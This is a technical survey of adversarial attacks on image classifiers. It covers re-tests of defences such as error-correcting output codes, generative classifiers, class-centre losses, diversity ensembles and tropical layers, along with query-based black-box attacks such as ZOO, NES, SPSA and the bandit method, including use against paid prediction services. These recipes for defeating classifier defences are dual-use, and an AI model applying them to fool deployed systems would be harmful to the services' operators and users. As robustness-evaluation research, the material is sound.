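An ordinary network has one logit per class, and changing a single logit can be enough to change the label. Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, instead gave each class k a codeword C_k of N bits, each −1 or +1. The network outputs N logits, one per bit. The function tanh squeezes each logit into the range from −1 to 1, and the probability of a class depends on how well the result matches its codeword:

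p_k = max( tanh(z)·C_k, 0 ) / sum_i max( tanh(z)·C_i, 0 )

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Verma and Swami took the codewords from a Hadamard matrix, in which any two rows differ in half their bits. With 16 bits, an attacker has to flip four just to make two classes tie. They also split the bits among several networks so that one change to the image would be less likely to flip many bits.

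On CIFAR-10, the 32-bit version kept 57.4% accuracy under PGD and 78% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 7% and 8% for an ordinary softmax network. Verma and Swami argued that the result did not come from gradient masking, because accuracy fell towards zero as the perturbation budget grew.

The coded network's accuracy on MNIST fell too slowly as the attack budget grew. It was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network can give that grey image only one label, so it must be wrong for the other nine digits. A perfect attack would therefore leave accuracy at about 11% at most, the share of the most common digit in the test set. Tramèr and colleagues took the 40% as a telltale sign of masking.

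They found a likely cause in the code. After squeezing the logits, the program took a logarithm, applied a softmax, and then took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy. In exact arithmetic the softmax undoes the first logarithm, but on a computer the sequence is numerically unstable.

The formula itself is also flat in places. The slope of tanh is 1 at a logit of 0 but only 0.0002 at a logit of 5, and above about 9 a 32-bit tanh rounds to 1. The max gives a class no gradient when its match is negative. When the output equals the correct codeword, every other Hadamard codeword has a match of zero, so all the rival classes are at this cut-off.

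Tramèr and colleagues removed the squeezing function and the logarithm and replaced the cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner margin, which lowered robust accuracy from 57% to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points and counted the attack as successful if it succeeded at any step, which lowered robust accuracy to below 5%.

Without tanh, the margin can change sign when the label does not. Suppose two codewords differ in eight bits. Seven of the logits favour the correct class by 3 each, and the eighth favours the rival by 30. The plain sum favours the rival by 9, but with tanh applied to each logit, the correct class still leads by about 6. A tester who uses the simplified loss therefore has to check every example on the unmodified network.

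### Attacking the bits directly

Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, compared two ways to adapt the Carlini-Wagner attack. The first computes the margin from the matches tanh(z)·C_k, which decide the label. The second ignores the classes and works on the bits. If t_i is bit i of the target's codeword, it minimises

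‖δ‖₂ − λ · min( min_i 2·t_i·z_i(x + δ), c )

where λ sets the balance between distance and success, and c is a confidence threshold. The attack pushes on whichever bit agrees least with the target until all of them agree by the required amount. Once every bit has the right sign, the label must be the target, so this loss does not have the fault of the plain sum.

Zhang and colleagues attacked 300 images from each dataset, with a random target for each image. The table gives success rates with their strongest settings.

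| Dataset and code length | Coded network, margin on matches | Coded network, attack on bits | Ordinary network, margin on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 32 bits | 42.3% | 93.3% | 81.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 bits | 92.6% | 98.6% | 100% |
| MNIST, 16 bits | 57.6% | 72.3% | 78% |

An attack on the margin on matches failed on more than half of the traffic signs, even though that margin changes sign exactly when the label does. Using the values before the tanh was not sufficient either. A third attack, which tried to reproduce the logits of images from the target class, also succeeded on only 42% of the traffic signs. The successful attack seems to have worked because it concentrated on the bit furthest from its target value.

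An attacker who sees only the probabilities could not reproduce the attack on bits. On CIFAR-10, ten probabilities that add up to 1 cannot determine sixteen logits. With 32 classes and 32 bits there are enough equations, but the max erases the negative matches and the division erases the overall scale. Such an attacker has little more to work with than the margin on matches, so the gap between 42.3% and 93.3% is a fair indication of how much the missing logits hinder an attacker on this model, even one who can compute gradients.

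The codes may still have given some protection. Judging by the signal-to-noise ratios that Zhang and colleagues report, the perturbations that fooled the coded networks were about 1.2 times as large as those that fooled the ordinary network on CIFAR-10, and 1.4 to 1.5 times as large on the other two datasets. These ratios are rough. The attacks had no distance limit, so their failures on ordinary networks show that optimisation was incomplete there too.

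Verma and Swami had also reported that the coded networks tended to give adversarial examples low probabilities, which might help users spot them. Raising c removes this warning sign. On CIFAR-10, increasing c from 0 to 5 raised the mean probability of the target class from 0.546 to 0.993, above the 0.908 that unaltered images received for their correct class. The success rate fell only from 88.0% to 82.7%, although the changes to the images became somewhat larger.

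### A redesign that kept some robustness

In the networks that failed these tests, the bits shared some of their early layers. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) gave every bit its own network. They attacked the result with both the cross-entropy and the margin loss, with and without tanh. They also tried keeping the last image that fooled the model instead of PGD's final image. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

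| Model | Cross-entropy, final image | Cross-entropy, last success | Margin, last success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, early layers shared by four bits | 8.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 16 bits, separate networks | 41.1% | 26.4% | 26.6% |
| 64 bits, early layers shared by four bits | 34.1% | 31.3% | 5.6% |
| 64 bits, separate networks | 37.6% | 34.0% | 23.6% |

With 16 bits, the choice of loss hardly mattered. The whole improvement came from keeping the last image that fooled the model, because PGD's steps, each a third of the budget, were large enough to carry an image over the decision boundary and back. With 64 bits, the loss mattered far more. The shared 64-bit model had 31% robust accuracy when attacked with only the cross-entropy loss, but less than 6% with the margin loss.

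The 16-bit model with separate networks kept 26.4% accuracy under the strongest L-infinity attack and 27.0% under the strongest L2 attack, while ordinary ensembles of 6 and 16 networks fell to almost zero. Philippon and Gagné also counted how many bits each attack flipped. When bits shared layers, attacks often flipped eight together, the full distance between two codewords. With separate networks, attacks more often flipped only about as many bits as needed to change the label, which supports the idea that independent bits are harder to flip at the same time. Adversarially training each bit's network on its own perturbations raised robust accuracy to 44.2% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 85.8% to 75.2%.

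The 26.4% figure is much better supported than the original 57.4%, but it is still an upper limit. All the attacks were untargeted, whereas Tramèr and colleagues got from 20% to 5% on the older design partly by targeting each wrong class in turn. A gradient-free attack would also be a useful check. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that neither Verma and Swami nor Tramèr and colleagues ran one on the codes.

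### Generative classifiers

A generative classifier asks how well each class would account for the image. In the version that Li, Bradshaw and Sharma proposed in 2019, an encoder network takes the image and a candidate class k and produces a distribution over hidden variables η. The model draws ten values of η and, from each, tries to reconstruct both the image and the label. Each draw receives a score with four terms:

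score = −(image error) − (label error) + log prior(η) − log posterior(η)

The label error is the cross-entropy between the reconstructed label and k. The last two terms compare the probability of η in general with the probability the encoder assigns it for this image. The logit for class k is the logarithm of the average of exp(score) over the ten draws, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A detector then rejects any image whose probabilities look unusual for the predicted class.

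The model therefore has logits, so an attacker can compute margins between them. Li and colleagues attacked all the components together, and their attacks did not reduce accuracy to zero even at three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

Tramèr and colleagues got their first clue from a gradient-free attack that added random noise to MNIST images a few thousand times and reduced accuracy to below 50%. The noise hardly mattered, because the model's scores varied so much between runs that it misclassified an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. Anyone could therefore fool it by submitting the same image repeatedly.

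They then compared the four terms across classes and found that only the label error differed much. The other three had little effect on which class the network predicted, but they still contributed to the gradient, and each class contributed its own random draws. The resulting noise probably obscured the useful gradient direction. Maximising only the correct class's label error, with 100 draws per gradient, lowered accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

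The detector caught 20% of these examples on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. Adding its test to the loss was slow and did not work. A simpler method did. The CIFAR-10 model does not look at pixels directly but at features Φ(x) from an ordinary pretrained network, so Tramèr and colleagues picked a real image x_t of another class and minimised

‖Φ(x') − Φ(x_t)‖²

Everything after Φ then receives nearly the same input as it would for a genuine image, so the classifier and the detector have little information to tell the two apart. In the detailed results, this attack succeeded every time. On MNIST, each example worked with a probability of about 90%, and fixing the random draws raised this to 100%.

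### Class-centre losses

Tianyu Pang and colleagues trained a network with a squared-distance loss instead of softmax cross-entropy. The network outputs a feature vector g(x), and each class i has a fixed centre μ_i. Training minimises ½‖g(x) − μ_y‖² for the correct class y, and the model predicts the class with the nearest centre.

For standard attacks, the logits were defined as z_i = −‖g(x) − μ_i‖² and passed through a softmax. PGD on the cross-entropy left 24% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues found that the largest logit was typically near 0 and all the others near −200. The exponential of −200 rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the untargeted cross-entropy has no gradient, as with defensive distillation.

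Dividing the logits by a large constant, which fixes the attack on distilled networks, lowered accuracy only to 18%. After this change, the attack may have pushed towards all nine wrong centres about equally, which may also happen on a distilled network.

Tramèr and colleagues instead minimised ‖g(x') − μ_t‖² for each wrong class t in turn, which left less than 0.5%. It is unclear how much of the gain came from using the distance and how much from choosing one target at a time. Expanding the squares gives the logit margin as

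z_t − z_y = 2 g(x)·(μ_t − μ_y) + constant

This margin is linear in the features, so it never saturates. When g(x) starts at the correct centre, the margin and the distance to μ_t have the same gradient direction. The directions differ later because minimising the distance also pulls back any feature that has drifted away from the target's centre. A targeted attack on the plain margin would show whether that correction matters, but the re-test does not include one.

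An attacker who sees only probabilities can recover the margin in 64-bit arithmetic but not the distance to a single centre, because that distance depends on a constant that the softmax discards.

### Ensemble-diversity training

Pang and colleagues had earlier proposed an ensemble that averages its members' softmax probabilities in the usual way but is trained differently. The training rewards the ensemble for spreading its averaged prediction over several classes, and the members for assigning different probabilities to the incorrect classes. An adversarial change that fools one member should then be less likely to fool the others.

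Nothing in this design flattens the loss, and Tramèr and colleagues kept the original loss function. They suspected the attack's settings, because the ensemble had beaten a leading adversarially trained network by 30.4% to 27.8% at a budget of 0.02. The designers had run PGD for 10 steps, each a tenth of the budget, so the attack could move a pixel by at most one budget in total. But PGD starts from a random point, and a pixel that starts near one limit may need to move almost twice that far to reach the other. This would also explain why, in the original results, an otherwise identical attack that started from the unaltered image did better than PGD.

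| Change to the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

Brendel and colleagues' attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original. It succeeded on images where PGD had stalled. A short attack can therefore make an averaged model look more robust than it is, even when the loss is sound, as happened with Grefenstette and colleagues' pair of ordinary networks.

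### Tropical layers

A tropical layer also classifies by distance to learned points, but it measures distance differently. For two vectors x and w,

d(x, w) = max_i (x_i − w_i) − min_i (x_i − w_i)

In *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Pasque, Teska and colleagues ended a convolutional network with a layer that has one learned point per class and assigns the label of the nearest point. They used 50 − d as each class's logit, where d is the distance to that class's point, so an attacker can run the Carlini-Wagner attack without any conversion.

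The table gives the share of MNIST test images that each model misclassified. The SPSA attack estimates the gradient from the loss at random nearby points.

| Model | PGD, L2 budget 2.8 | Carlini-Wagner | PGD, L-infinity budget 0.1 | SPSA, L-infinity budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 36.39% | 99.25% | 16.44% | 30.33% |
| Tropical network | 27.59% | 5.97% | 8.74% | 3.91% |
| Tropical network, adversarially trained | 12.37% | 22.38% | 3.21% | 2.77% |

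Pasque and colleagues concluded that the tropical network is especially robust to the Carlini-Wagner attack, but their own figures suggest that the optimiser failed. On one of the other networks, the attack's successful examples lay at a mean L2 distance of 5.59, so it evidently had no distance limit, and its failures are no better evidence of robustness than those on the Gaussian-process hybrid. PGD found more than four times as many errors as the Carlini-Wagner attack, within an L2 distance of 2.8. Adversarial training should make the Carlini-Wagner attack harder, but the attack succeeded nearly four times as often after it. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, adversarial training raised the error from 42% to 94%.

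The advantage under PGD is smaller and uncertain. SPSA beat PGD on the ordinary network, 30.33% to 16.44%, so PGD missed many adversarial examples even there.

Gradients are a poor guide because the distance d depends on only two features at any moment, the one with the largest difference and the one with the smallest. Suppose the features are (10, −10, 0) and the learned points are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0.5, 0). The distances are 20 and 19.5, so the second class wins by 0.5. A small increase in the first feature raises both distances equally, as does a small decrease in the second, and a small change in the third has no effect. The slope of the margin is therefore exactly zero in every direction, even though the margin is only 0.5. Pasque and colleagues drew such flat regions for a small example and suggested that these regions might be why the attack fails.

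Having the logits does not help here, because the flatness arises in the layer that computes them. A log-probability margin would equal the logit margin and be just as flat.

*Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) narrows the claim to robustness against attacks that use plain gradient descent. Outside the flat regions, the slope jumps whenever a different feature becomes the largest or smallest, so fixed-step descent can bounce back and forth without progress. The paper also proposes an attack effective against tropical networks and tests it on MNIST with LeNet5, a small early convolutional network.

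The apparent immunity of tropical networks therefore does not extend to an attack designed for their output layer. Success rates cannot show whether fooling these networks takes larger input changes than fooling ordinary ones. That would require comparing the size of the changes under attacks that nearly always succeed on both.

### Fitting a loss to an output layer

These cases suggest a way to test an unfamiliar model. The tester starts with the scores that the model compares to choose a label, such as codeword matches or negative distances, and defines the margin as the correct class's score minus another class's score. The tester can then remove any later function that preserves the order of the scores, such as the softmax or the fixed floor in robustmax, because removing it leaves every label unchanged.

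The tester next follows the gradient from the margin back to the pixels to find where it disappears. Printing the scores for a few images may be enough, as it was for the class-centre model, whose logits were 0 and −200. Functions inside the scores, such as tanh in the coded networks or the maximum in the tropical distance, are harder to deal with because removing or smoothing them changes the classifier. The tester therefore uses the altered version only to find adversarial examples, then checks them on the original.

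Tramèr and colleagues recommend a "consistent" loss, meaning that a higher value always gives a stronger attack. They did not follow this rule when they attacked EMPIR, an ensemble in which three networks of different numerical precision vote on the label. A vote count has no useful gradient, so they averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran PGD on the cross-entropy. This loss is inconsistent because the average can favour the correct class even when two of the three networks have been fooled. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, whereas EMPIR's designers had reported 13.5% at the larger budget of 0.1, so a simple but imperfect loss is worth trying before a complicated one.

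Once the loss has a usable gradient, the attacker proceeds as with any network, targeting each wrong class separately, restarting from random points, keeping any successful example found along the way, and adding steps until accuracy stops falling. These methods cut the coded networks' accuracy by about 15 points after the loss was changed, and reduced the diverse ensemble's accuracy to zero with its original loss.

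The same reasoning extends to other output layers. Prototype networks compare features with learned examples, and hyperbolic networks measure distances in a curved space, so a tester could attack the distance to a rival's nearest prototype, as with class centres. An evidential network computes a non-negative amount of evidence e_i for each of m classes and reports

p_i = (e_i + 1) / ( sum_j e_j + m )

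If the evidence comes from a function that replaces negative values with zero, the gradient is zero for a class without evidence, and taking the logarithm of p_i does not restore it. The tester would need the values from before that function. This follows from the formulas, but only an experiment could show how much using those values would reduce a particular model's accuracy.

### Which claims get re-tested

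Tramèr and colleagues succeeded against all thirteen defences they selected, but this does not show that every unusual output layer is weak. They chose defences that had been accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences and that clearly illustrated an idea, and they took only one where they expected several to fail in the same way. They published every case they had selected, so they did not pick the results afterwards. But a defence that illustrates a mistake makes a better lesson than a sound one, and researchers have more reason to re-test a surprising claim than a modest one. A re-test that confirms the original figure is also probably less likely to be published.

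The individual findings are still solid. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams confirmed that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues do not claim that the underlying techniques have no merit.

One of the thirteen re-tested defenses kept much of its robustness. It has a separate detector for each class, adversarially trained to reject altered images of other classes, and it chooses the label whose detector gives the highest score. The re-test lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 55% to 37% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. That is slightly below what ordinary adversarial training achieves, so the unusual output layer may not have contributed to the remaining robustness.

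## Query experiments that estimate the gradient from probabilities

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker had access to the model's gradients. A customer of a prediction service doesn't, but can submit images and read the probabilities. If the service runs a softmax network and reports enough digits, the customer can compute the margin between any two logits from the log-probabilities. The customer then lacks only the gradient, so experiments on such networks show how much a missing gradient hinders an attacker, separately from missing logits.

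### Measuring a slope with two queries

An attacker can measure how steeply the loss f changes with one pixel by nudging that pixel up and down and comparing the results:

∂f/∂x_i ≈ ( f(x + h·e_i) − f(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h

Here h is a small number, and e_i is 1 at pixel value i and 0 everywhere else. The error of this finite difference shrinks in proportion to h². But a smaller h also brings the two losses closer together, until rounding hides the difference between them.

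Estimating the gradient takes two queries per pixel value. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so one full estimate takes 536,406 queries. Comparing each nudged image with the unaltered one instead reduces this to 268,204 but makes the estimate less accurate. A white-box attacker gets the whole gradient from a single backward pass through the network. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues put the price of one commercial image classifier at $2.40 or more per 1,000 queries. At $2.40, the 536,406 queries for one estimate would cost about $1,300, and an attack needs many estimates.

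### ZOO: the Carlini-Wagner attack by queries

Chen and colleagues made the approach practical with ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), which optimises a function using only its values. ZOO keeps the Carlini-Wagner objective, ‖δ‖₂² + c·f, and computes f as the log-probability margin. It replaces the gradient with finite differences, using a step size of h = 0.0001.

ZOO doesn't wait for a full gradient. In each iteration it picks 128 coordinates at random, measures their slopes with 256 queries and updates only those coordinates. The updates follow Adam, which keeps a running average of each coordinate's slope and squared slope and scales the step accordingly. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which divides the slope by the second derivative:

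∂²f/∂x_i² ≈ ( f(x + h·e_i) − 2f(x) + f(x − h·e_i) ) / h²

Newton's method also uses the second derivative, and estimating it takes only one more query, f(x), which all the coordinates share. Yet Adam usually did better. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, its mean L2 distance was 0.40, compared with 0.54 for Newton's method. Rounding may be the reason, since dividing by h² when h is 0.0001 turns an error of one millionth in f into an error of 100 in the second derivative.

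Large images need three further techniques:

- **A smaller search space.** ZOO optimises a coarse pattern of 32 × 32 × 3 values and enlarges it to the size of the image before adding it. This leaves 3,072 unknowns instead of 268,203.
- **A hierarchical search.** If progress stalls, ZOO enlarges the pattern to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128, starting from what it has found so far.
- **Importance sampling.** In the larger spaces, ZOO divides the image into regions and more often picks coordinates from regions where the pixels have already changed most, usually near the main object.

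Chen and colleagues tested all three techniques on a photograph of a bagel, which Inception-v3 recognised with 97% confidence. The target class, "grand piano", started at 0.0006%. ZOO first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without importance sampling, it first succeeded at iteration 17,403, and without the hierarchical search, it had not succeeded when the run ended at iteration 20,000. The test used a single image, so it is weak evidence of how much each technique helps in general.

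The same photograph illustrates why Chen and colleagues called the logarithm essential, although they give no results without it. The log-probability margin between bagel and piano starts at about 12. Suppose that nudging a pixel up and down by 0.0001 changes the piano's logit by 0.0002. The log-probability margin then changes by the same amount, which is large enough to measure in 32-bit arithmetic. The difference between the raw probabilities changes by only about two billionths, far less than the gap of 60 billionths between neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.97. An attack that used the raw margin could still measure which pixel changes lower the bagel's logit, but it could hardly detect which ones raise the piano's.

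### ZOO compared with the white-box attack

| Dataset and type of attack | Success, white-box | Success, ZOO | Mean L2 distance, white-box | Mean L2 distance, ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, targeted | 100% | 98.9% | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% | 100% | 0.180 | 0.200 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100% | 96.8% | 0.380 | 0.399 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | 100% | 88.9% | 0.373 | 1.199 |

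On MNIST, ZOO reached almost the same distance as the white-box attack without using logits or exact gradients, but it needed many more queries. It ran up to 3,000 iterations for each value of c and tried up to nine values, which allows almost 7 million queries per image.

On ImageNet, ZOO failed on 11% of images, and its successful examples lay about three times as far from the originals as those of the white-box attack. The missing gradient only partly explains this. ZOO stopped after 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, which is less than one full gradient estimate would take. It also searched only the coarse 32 × 32 patterns, which may not include the nearest adversarial example. The bagel was one of the failures in this experiment, and ZOO fooled the network on it only after moving to a larger search space. Chen and colleagues also fixed c at 10 for Inception-v3, because a binary search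 would have taken too much computation, so the attacks could have reached shorter distances than these.

The original attack's tanh substitution made the estimated gradients vanish on MNIST, because most pixels there are fully black or white and the function is nearly flat at those values. Chen and colleagues clipped the pixels on MNIST instead, but kept tanh on CIFAR-10, where it converged faster.

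### Natural evolution strategies

Instead of measuring one pixel at a time, an attacker can nudge all of them at once in a random direction. Ilyas and colleagues did this with natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that estimates the gradient of the loss averaged over random noise around the image. With n directions u_i drawn from a normal distribution, a noise size σ and a target class t, the estimate is

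g = (1 / 2nσ) sum_i [ p_t(x + σu_i) − p_t(x − σu_i) ] u_i

The estimate g weights each direction by how much it raises the target's probability. The attack then takes a PGD step along the sign of g, with momentum. In the targeted attack on Inception-v3 mentioned earlier, σ was 0.001 and each estimate used 50 queries. The median of 11,550 queries was therefore enough for 231 steps, and was about 1/46 of the number needed for one full finite-difference estimate.

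NES uses the raw probability p_t as its loss, without a logarithm. The gradient of p_t is p_t times the gradient of log p_t, so a sign-based step is the same for both. A small p_t also keeps its precision as long as it is not subtracted from a large probability. ZOO has neither advantage with raw probabilities, because it weighs the loss against the distance and its margin subtracts one class's probability from another's. If a service rounds p_t to zero, however, NES cannot estimate the gradient.

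A gradient estimate from 50 queries is very rough. With k random directions in d dimensions, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(k/d). For 25 pairs of queries on an Inception-v3 image, this is about 0.01, so only slightly more than half of the signs are right. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how much accuracy an attack needs by taking a single gradient-sign step with the true sign for a random 20% of coordinates and random signs for the rest. This fooled the network on more than 60% of ImageNet images at an L-infinity budget of 0.05. NES can work with much worse estimates because it takes hundreds of steps, over which the errors partly cancel and the small correct component accumulates.

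### SPSA

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is an older optimisation method that differs from NES mainly in its choice of directions. Every entry of a direction v_i is +1 or −1, each with probability one half:

g = (1/n) sum_i [ ( f(x + δv_i) − f(x − δv_i) ) / 2δ ] v_i

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a gradient estimate that needs two queries however many pixels the image has, while finite differences need two queries per pixel value. The two-query estimate gives less information about the gradient, so attackers average estimates over many directions.

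In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) ran SPSA on the logit margin, with δ = 0.01 and Adam for the updates. They compared it with NES and a basic ZOO on 100 ImageNet images, attacking a ResNet-50 with an L-infinity budget of 2/255 and at most 300 steps per attack. The table gives the accuracy remaining after each attack. The batch size is the number of finite-difference estimates used for each step.

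| Batch size | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES perform almost equally well, so the distribution of the random directions hardly matters. Both update every pixel a little, which works better than updating a few pixels accurately, as ZOO does, although ZOO was tested without its smaller search space or importance sampling. On CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 values, all three attacks reduced accuracy to zero with fewer than 32,768 model evaluations.

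Uesato and colleagues had full access to the models and used SPSA mainly to test defences that block gradients. One defence compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it, a step that has no useful derivative. Adversarial examples transferred from the undefended network reduced accuracy to 15% on ImageNet, and SPSA on the complete system reduced it to 0%. SPSA also reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, which repairs an image through a long optimisation before classifying it, from 75% to 10% on CIFAR-10. Exact gradients vanish when backpropagated through that optimisation, but SPSA avoids this problem because it only compares outputs. SPSA is therefore useful even to a tester who has the code, as long as changing the image measurably changes the loss.

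### The bandit method

NES estimates the gradient from scratch at every step. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry concluded that a better formula could not extract more from the same queries unless the attacker knew something about the gradient in advance. Each pair of queries gives the gradient's component along one direction, so k pairs give k linear equations in d unknowns. The standard solution is the least-squares solution of smallest length. The three researchers proved that this solution is optimal in a certain sense and argued that NES nearly matches it.

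The proven bound on the difference is too loose to support the conclusion. For 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized image, it allows the two estimates' inner products with the gradient g to differ by 1.25‖g‖², more than the maximum possible least-squares inner product. The conclusion is still sound, because 100 random directions in 300,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, and the two estimates agree up to scale when the directions are perpendicular and equal in length.

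An attacker knows two things about the gradient in advance, which Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry call priors. First, the gradient changes slowly during an NES attack, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 between successive steps. Second, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so averaging the gradient over square tiles barely changes its direction. Using tiles of 6 × 6 pixels reduces the number of values to estimate by a factor of 36, to about 7,500.

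The attack treats the estimate as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses an action and learns only how well that action did. It carries a running guess v of the gradient from step to step, with one value per tile and colour channel. Each round draws a random direction u and tests the guess on either side of v:

Δ = [ L(x + h(v + δu)) − L(x + h(v − δu)) ] / (δh) · u

L is the classification loss, which an attacker can compute as −log p_y, and h sets how far the test images are from x. The attack shifts v towards Δ and moves the image along v, or along the sign of v under an L-infinity budget. Each step takes two queries, whereas the NES attack in the same comparison used 100 per step under L-infinity and 10 under L2.

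The table shows untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries. The means cover successful attacks only.

| Attack | Failures, L-infinity | Mean queries, L-infinity | Failures, L2 | Mean queries, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandit, time prior | 11.6% | 1,781 | 30.4% | 2,690 |
| Bandit, both priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 15.5% | 1,858 |

Under L-infinity, the bandit method with both priors needed an average of 703 queries on the images that NES also fooled, while NES needed 1,735. But on the older network VGG16 with an L2 budget, the bandit method failed more often than NES (17.2% of images against 11.6%), though Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry had tuned both attacks only on Inception-v3.

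The query limit affects the failure rate as much as the choice of method does. NES fails here on 22% of images in the untargeted task, which is easier, but it failed on fewer than 1% in the targeted task when it could use up to a million queries.

### The same network with and without gradients

In experiments on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, Uesato and colleagues found that PGD with exact gradients left 47% accuracy and SPSA left 51%. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. SPSA was allowed a very large number of queries, with batches of 8,192 and up to 100 steps.

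Estimating the gradient lowers the success rate more when fewer queries are allowed. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports success rates of 47.2% for white-box PGD, 38.6% for the bandit method and 29.5% for NES. PGD took 20 steps, while successful attacks averaged 1,877 queries with the bandit method and 2,872 with NES. The paper's own query attack, which searches over combinations of pixel changes without estimating a gradient, did slightly better than PGD. PGD's success rate is therefore not the highest possible, and lacking the gradient may reduce success by somewhat more than the gap to PGD.

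These networks have ordinary logits, which Uesato and colleagues read directly. An attacker with accurate log-probabilities would have measured the same margins, so the gaps of 4 to 18 percentage points come from the missing gradient and the limited number of queries.

A model's probabilities do not always determine a usable margin. Chen and colleagues note that ZOO can attack any classifier that returns probabilities, and they list Bradshaw and colleagues' Gaussian-process hybrid among the defences that replace a network's internal representation. They did not try ZOO on the hybrid, whose log-probability margin levels off at about 9.1 on MNIST. In that flat region, two nearby queries return nearly the same value, and the difference can be smaller than the rounding error. Finite differences would then do worse than the exact gradient, unless the attacker changed the image enough to leave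 the region.

### How stable the query counts are

Later papers re-ran NES and the bandit method on ImageNet with L-infinity budgets and reported widely varying failure rates. Under the same limit of 10,000 queries, *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) found that NES failed on 26% of images and the bandit method on 7%. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) tested three networks and measured failure rates of 6.5% to 13.2% for NES and 3.4% to 8.4% for the bandit method. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) reported 5.4% for NES and 3.9% for the bandit method. The bandit method consistently needed 24% to 40% fewer queries, so the ranking of the two methods on ImageNet is more reliable than their failure rates.

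On small images, even the ranking of the attacks can change. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* reports that on CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget, the bandit method failed on 95% of images and NES on 37%. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, which searched for good settings for both attacks on CIFAR-10, found that the bandit method did better than NES. The networks differed, but unsuitable settings are a likely reason for the 95% failure rate.

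Attacks that use only the sign of each pixel's gradient don't need to estimate the gradient's size. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* introduces SignHunter, which guesses a sign for every pixel, then flips the signs in progressively smaller blocks and keeps each flip that improves the loss. On MNIST with an L-infinity budget, SignHunter fooled the network on every image with 11 queries on average, while NES and the bandit method each failed on more than 60% of images.

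### Gradient estimation in 2026

Gradient estimation is still in regular use. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) names it and random search as the two common ways to attack a model through its scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes score-based attacks in general as zeroth-order minimisation of a margin loss within a query budget. Dashtbani and colleagues review ZOO, the bandit method and SignHunter as attacks that a defence must consider.

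Many newer attacks take their prior from another network. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks in a common framework and found that score-based attacks that use a surrogate network were the most query-efficient. It also found that images far from the decision boundary take more queries to attack, and that the newer architectures ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resist query attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

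*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies six of these attacks inside a diffusion model instead of directly to pixels. The model produces an image by removing noise in small steps from a compressed representation, the latent. The method first runs the last five steps backwards, which turns the original image into a slightly noisy latent. It then removes the noise again, and a query attack adjusts the latent by at most 0.1 per value before the first step and after each one. The query attack decodes the latent into an image, submits it to the classifier and reads the probabilities.

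The loss is log p_c, where c is currently the most likely wrong class. The log-probability margin also includes the log-probability of the correct class, but that term is almost constant while the correct class has nearly all the probability, so omitting it makes little difference.

Each of the six adjustments can use up to Q queries, so an image takes at most 6Q. The table gives the mean accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers, which was 89.4% on the original images. ZOsignSGD resembles NES but compares each perturbed image with the unaltered one, so it tests almost twice as many directions with the same number of queries.

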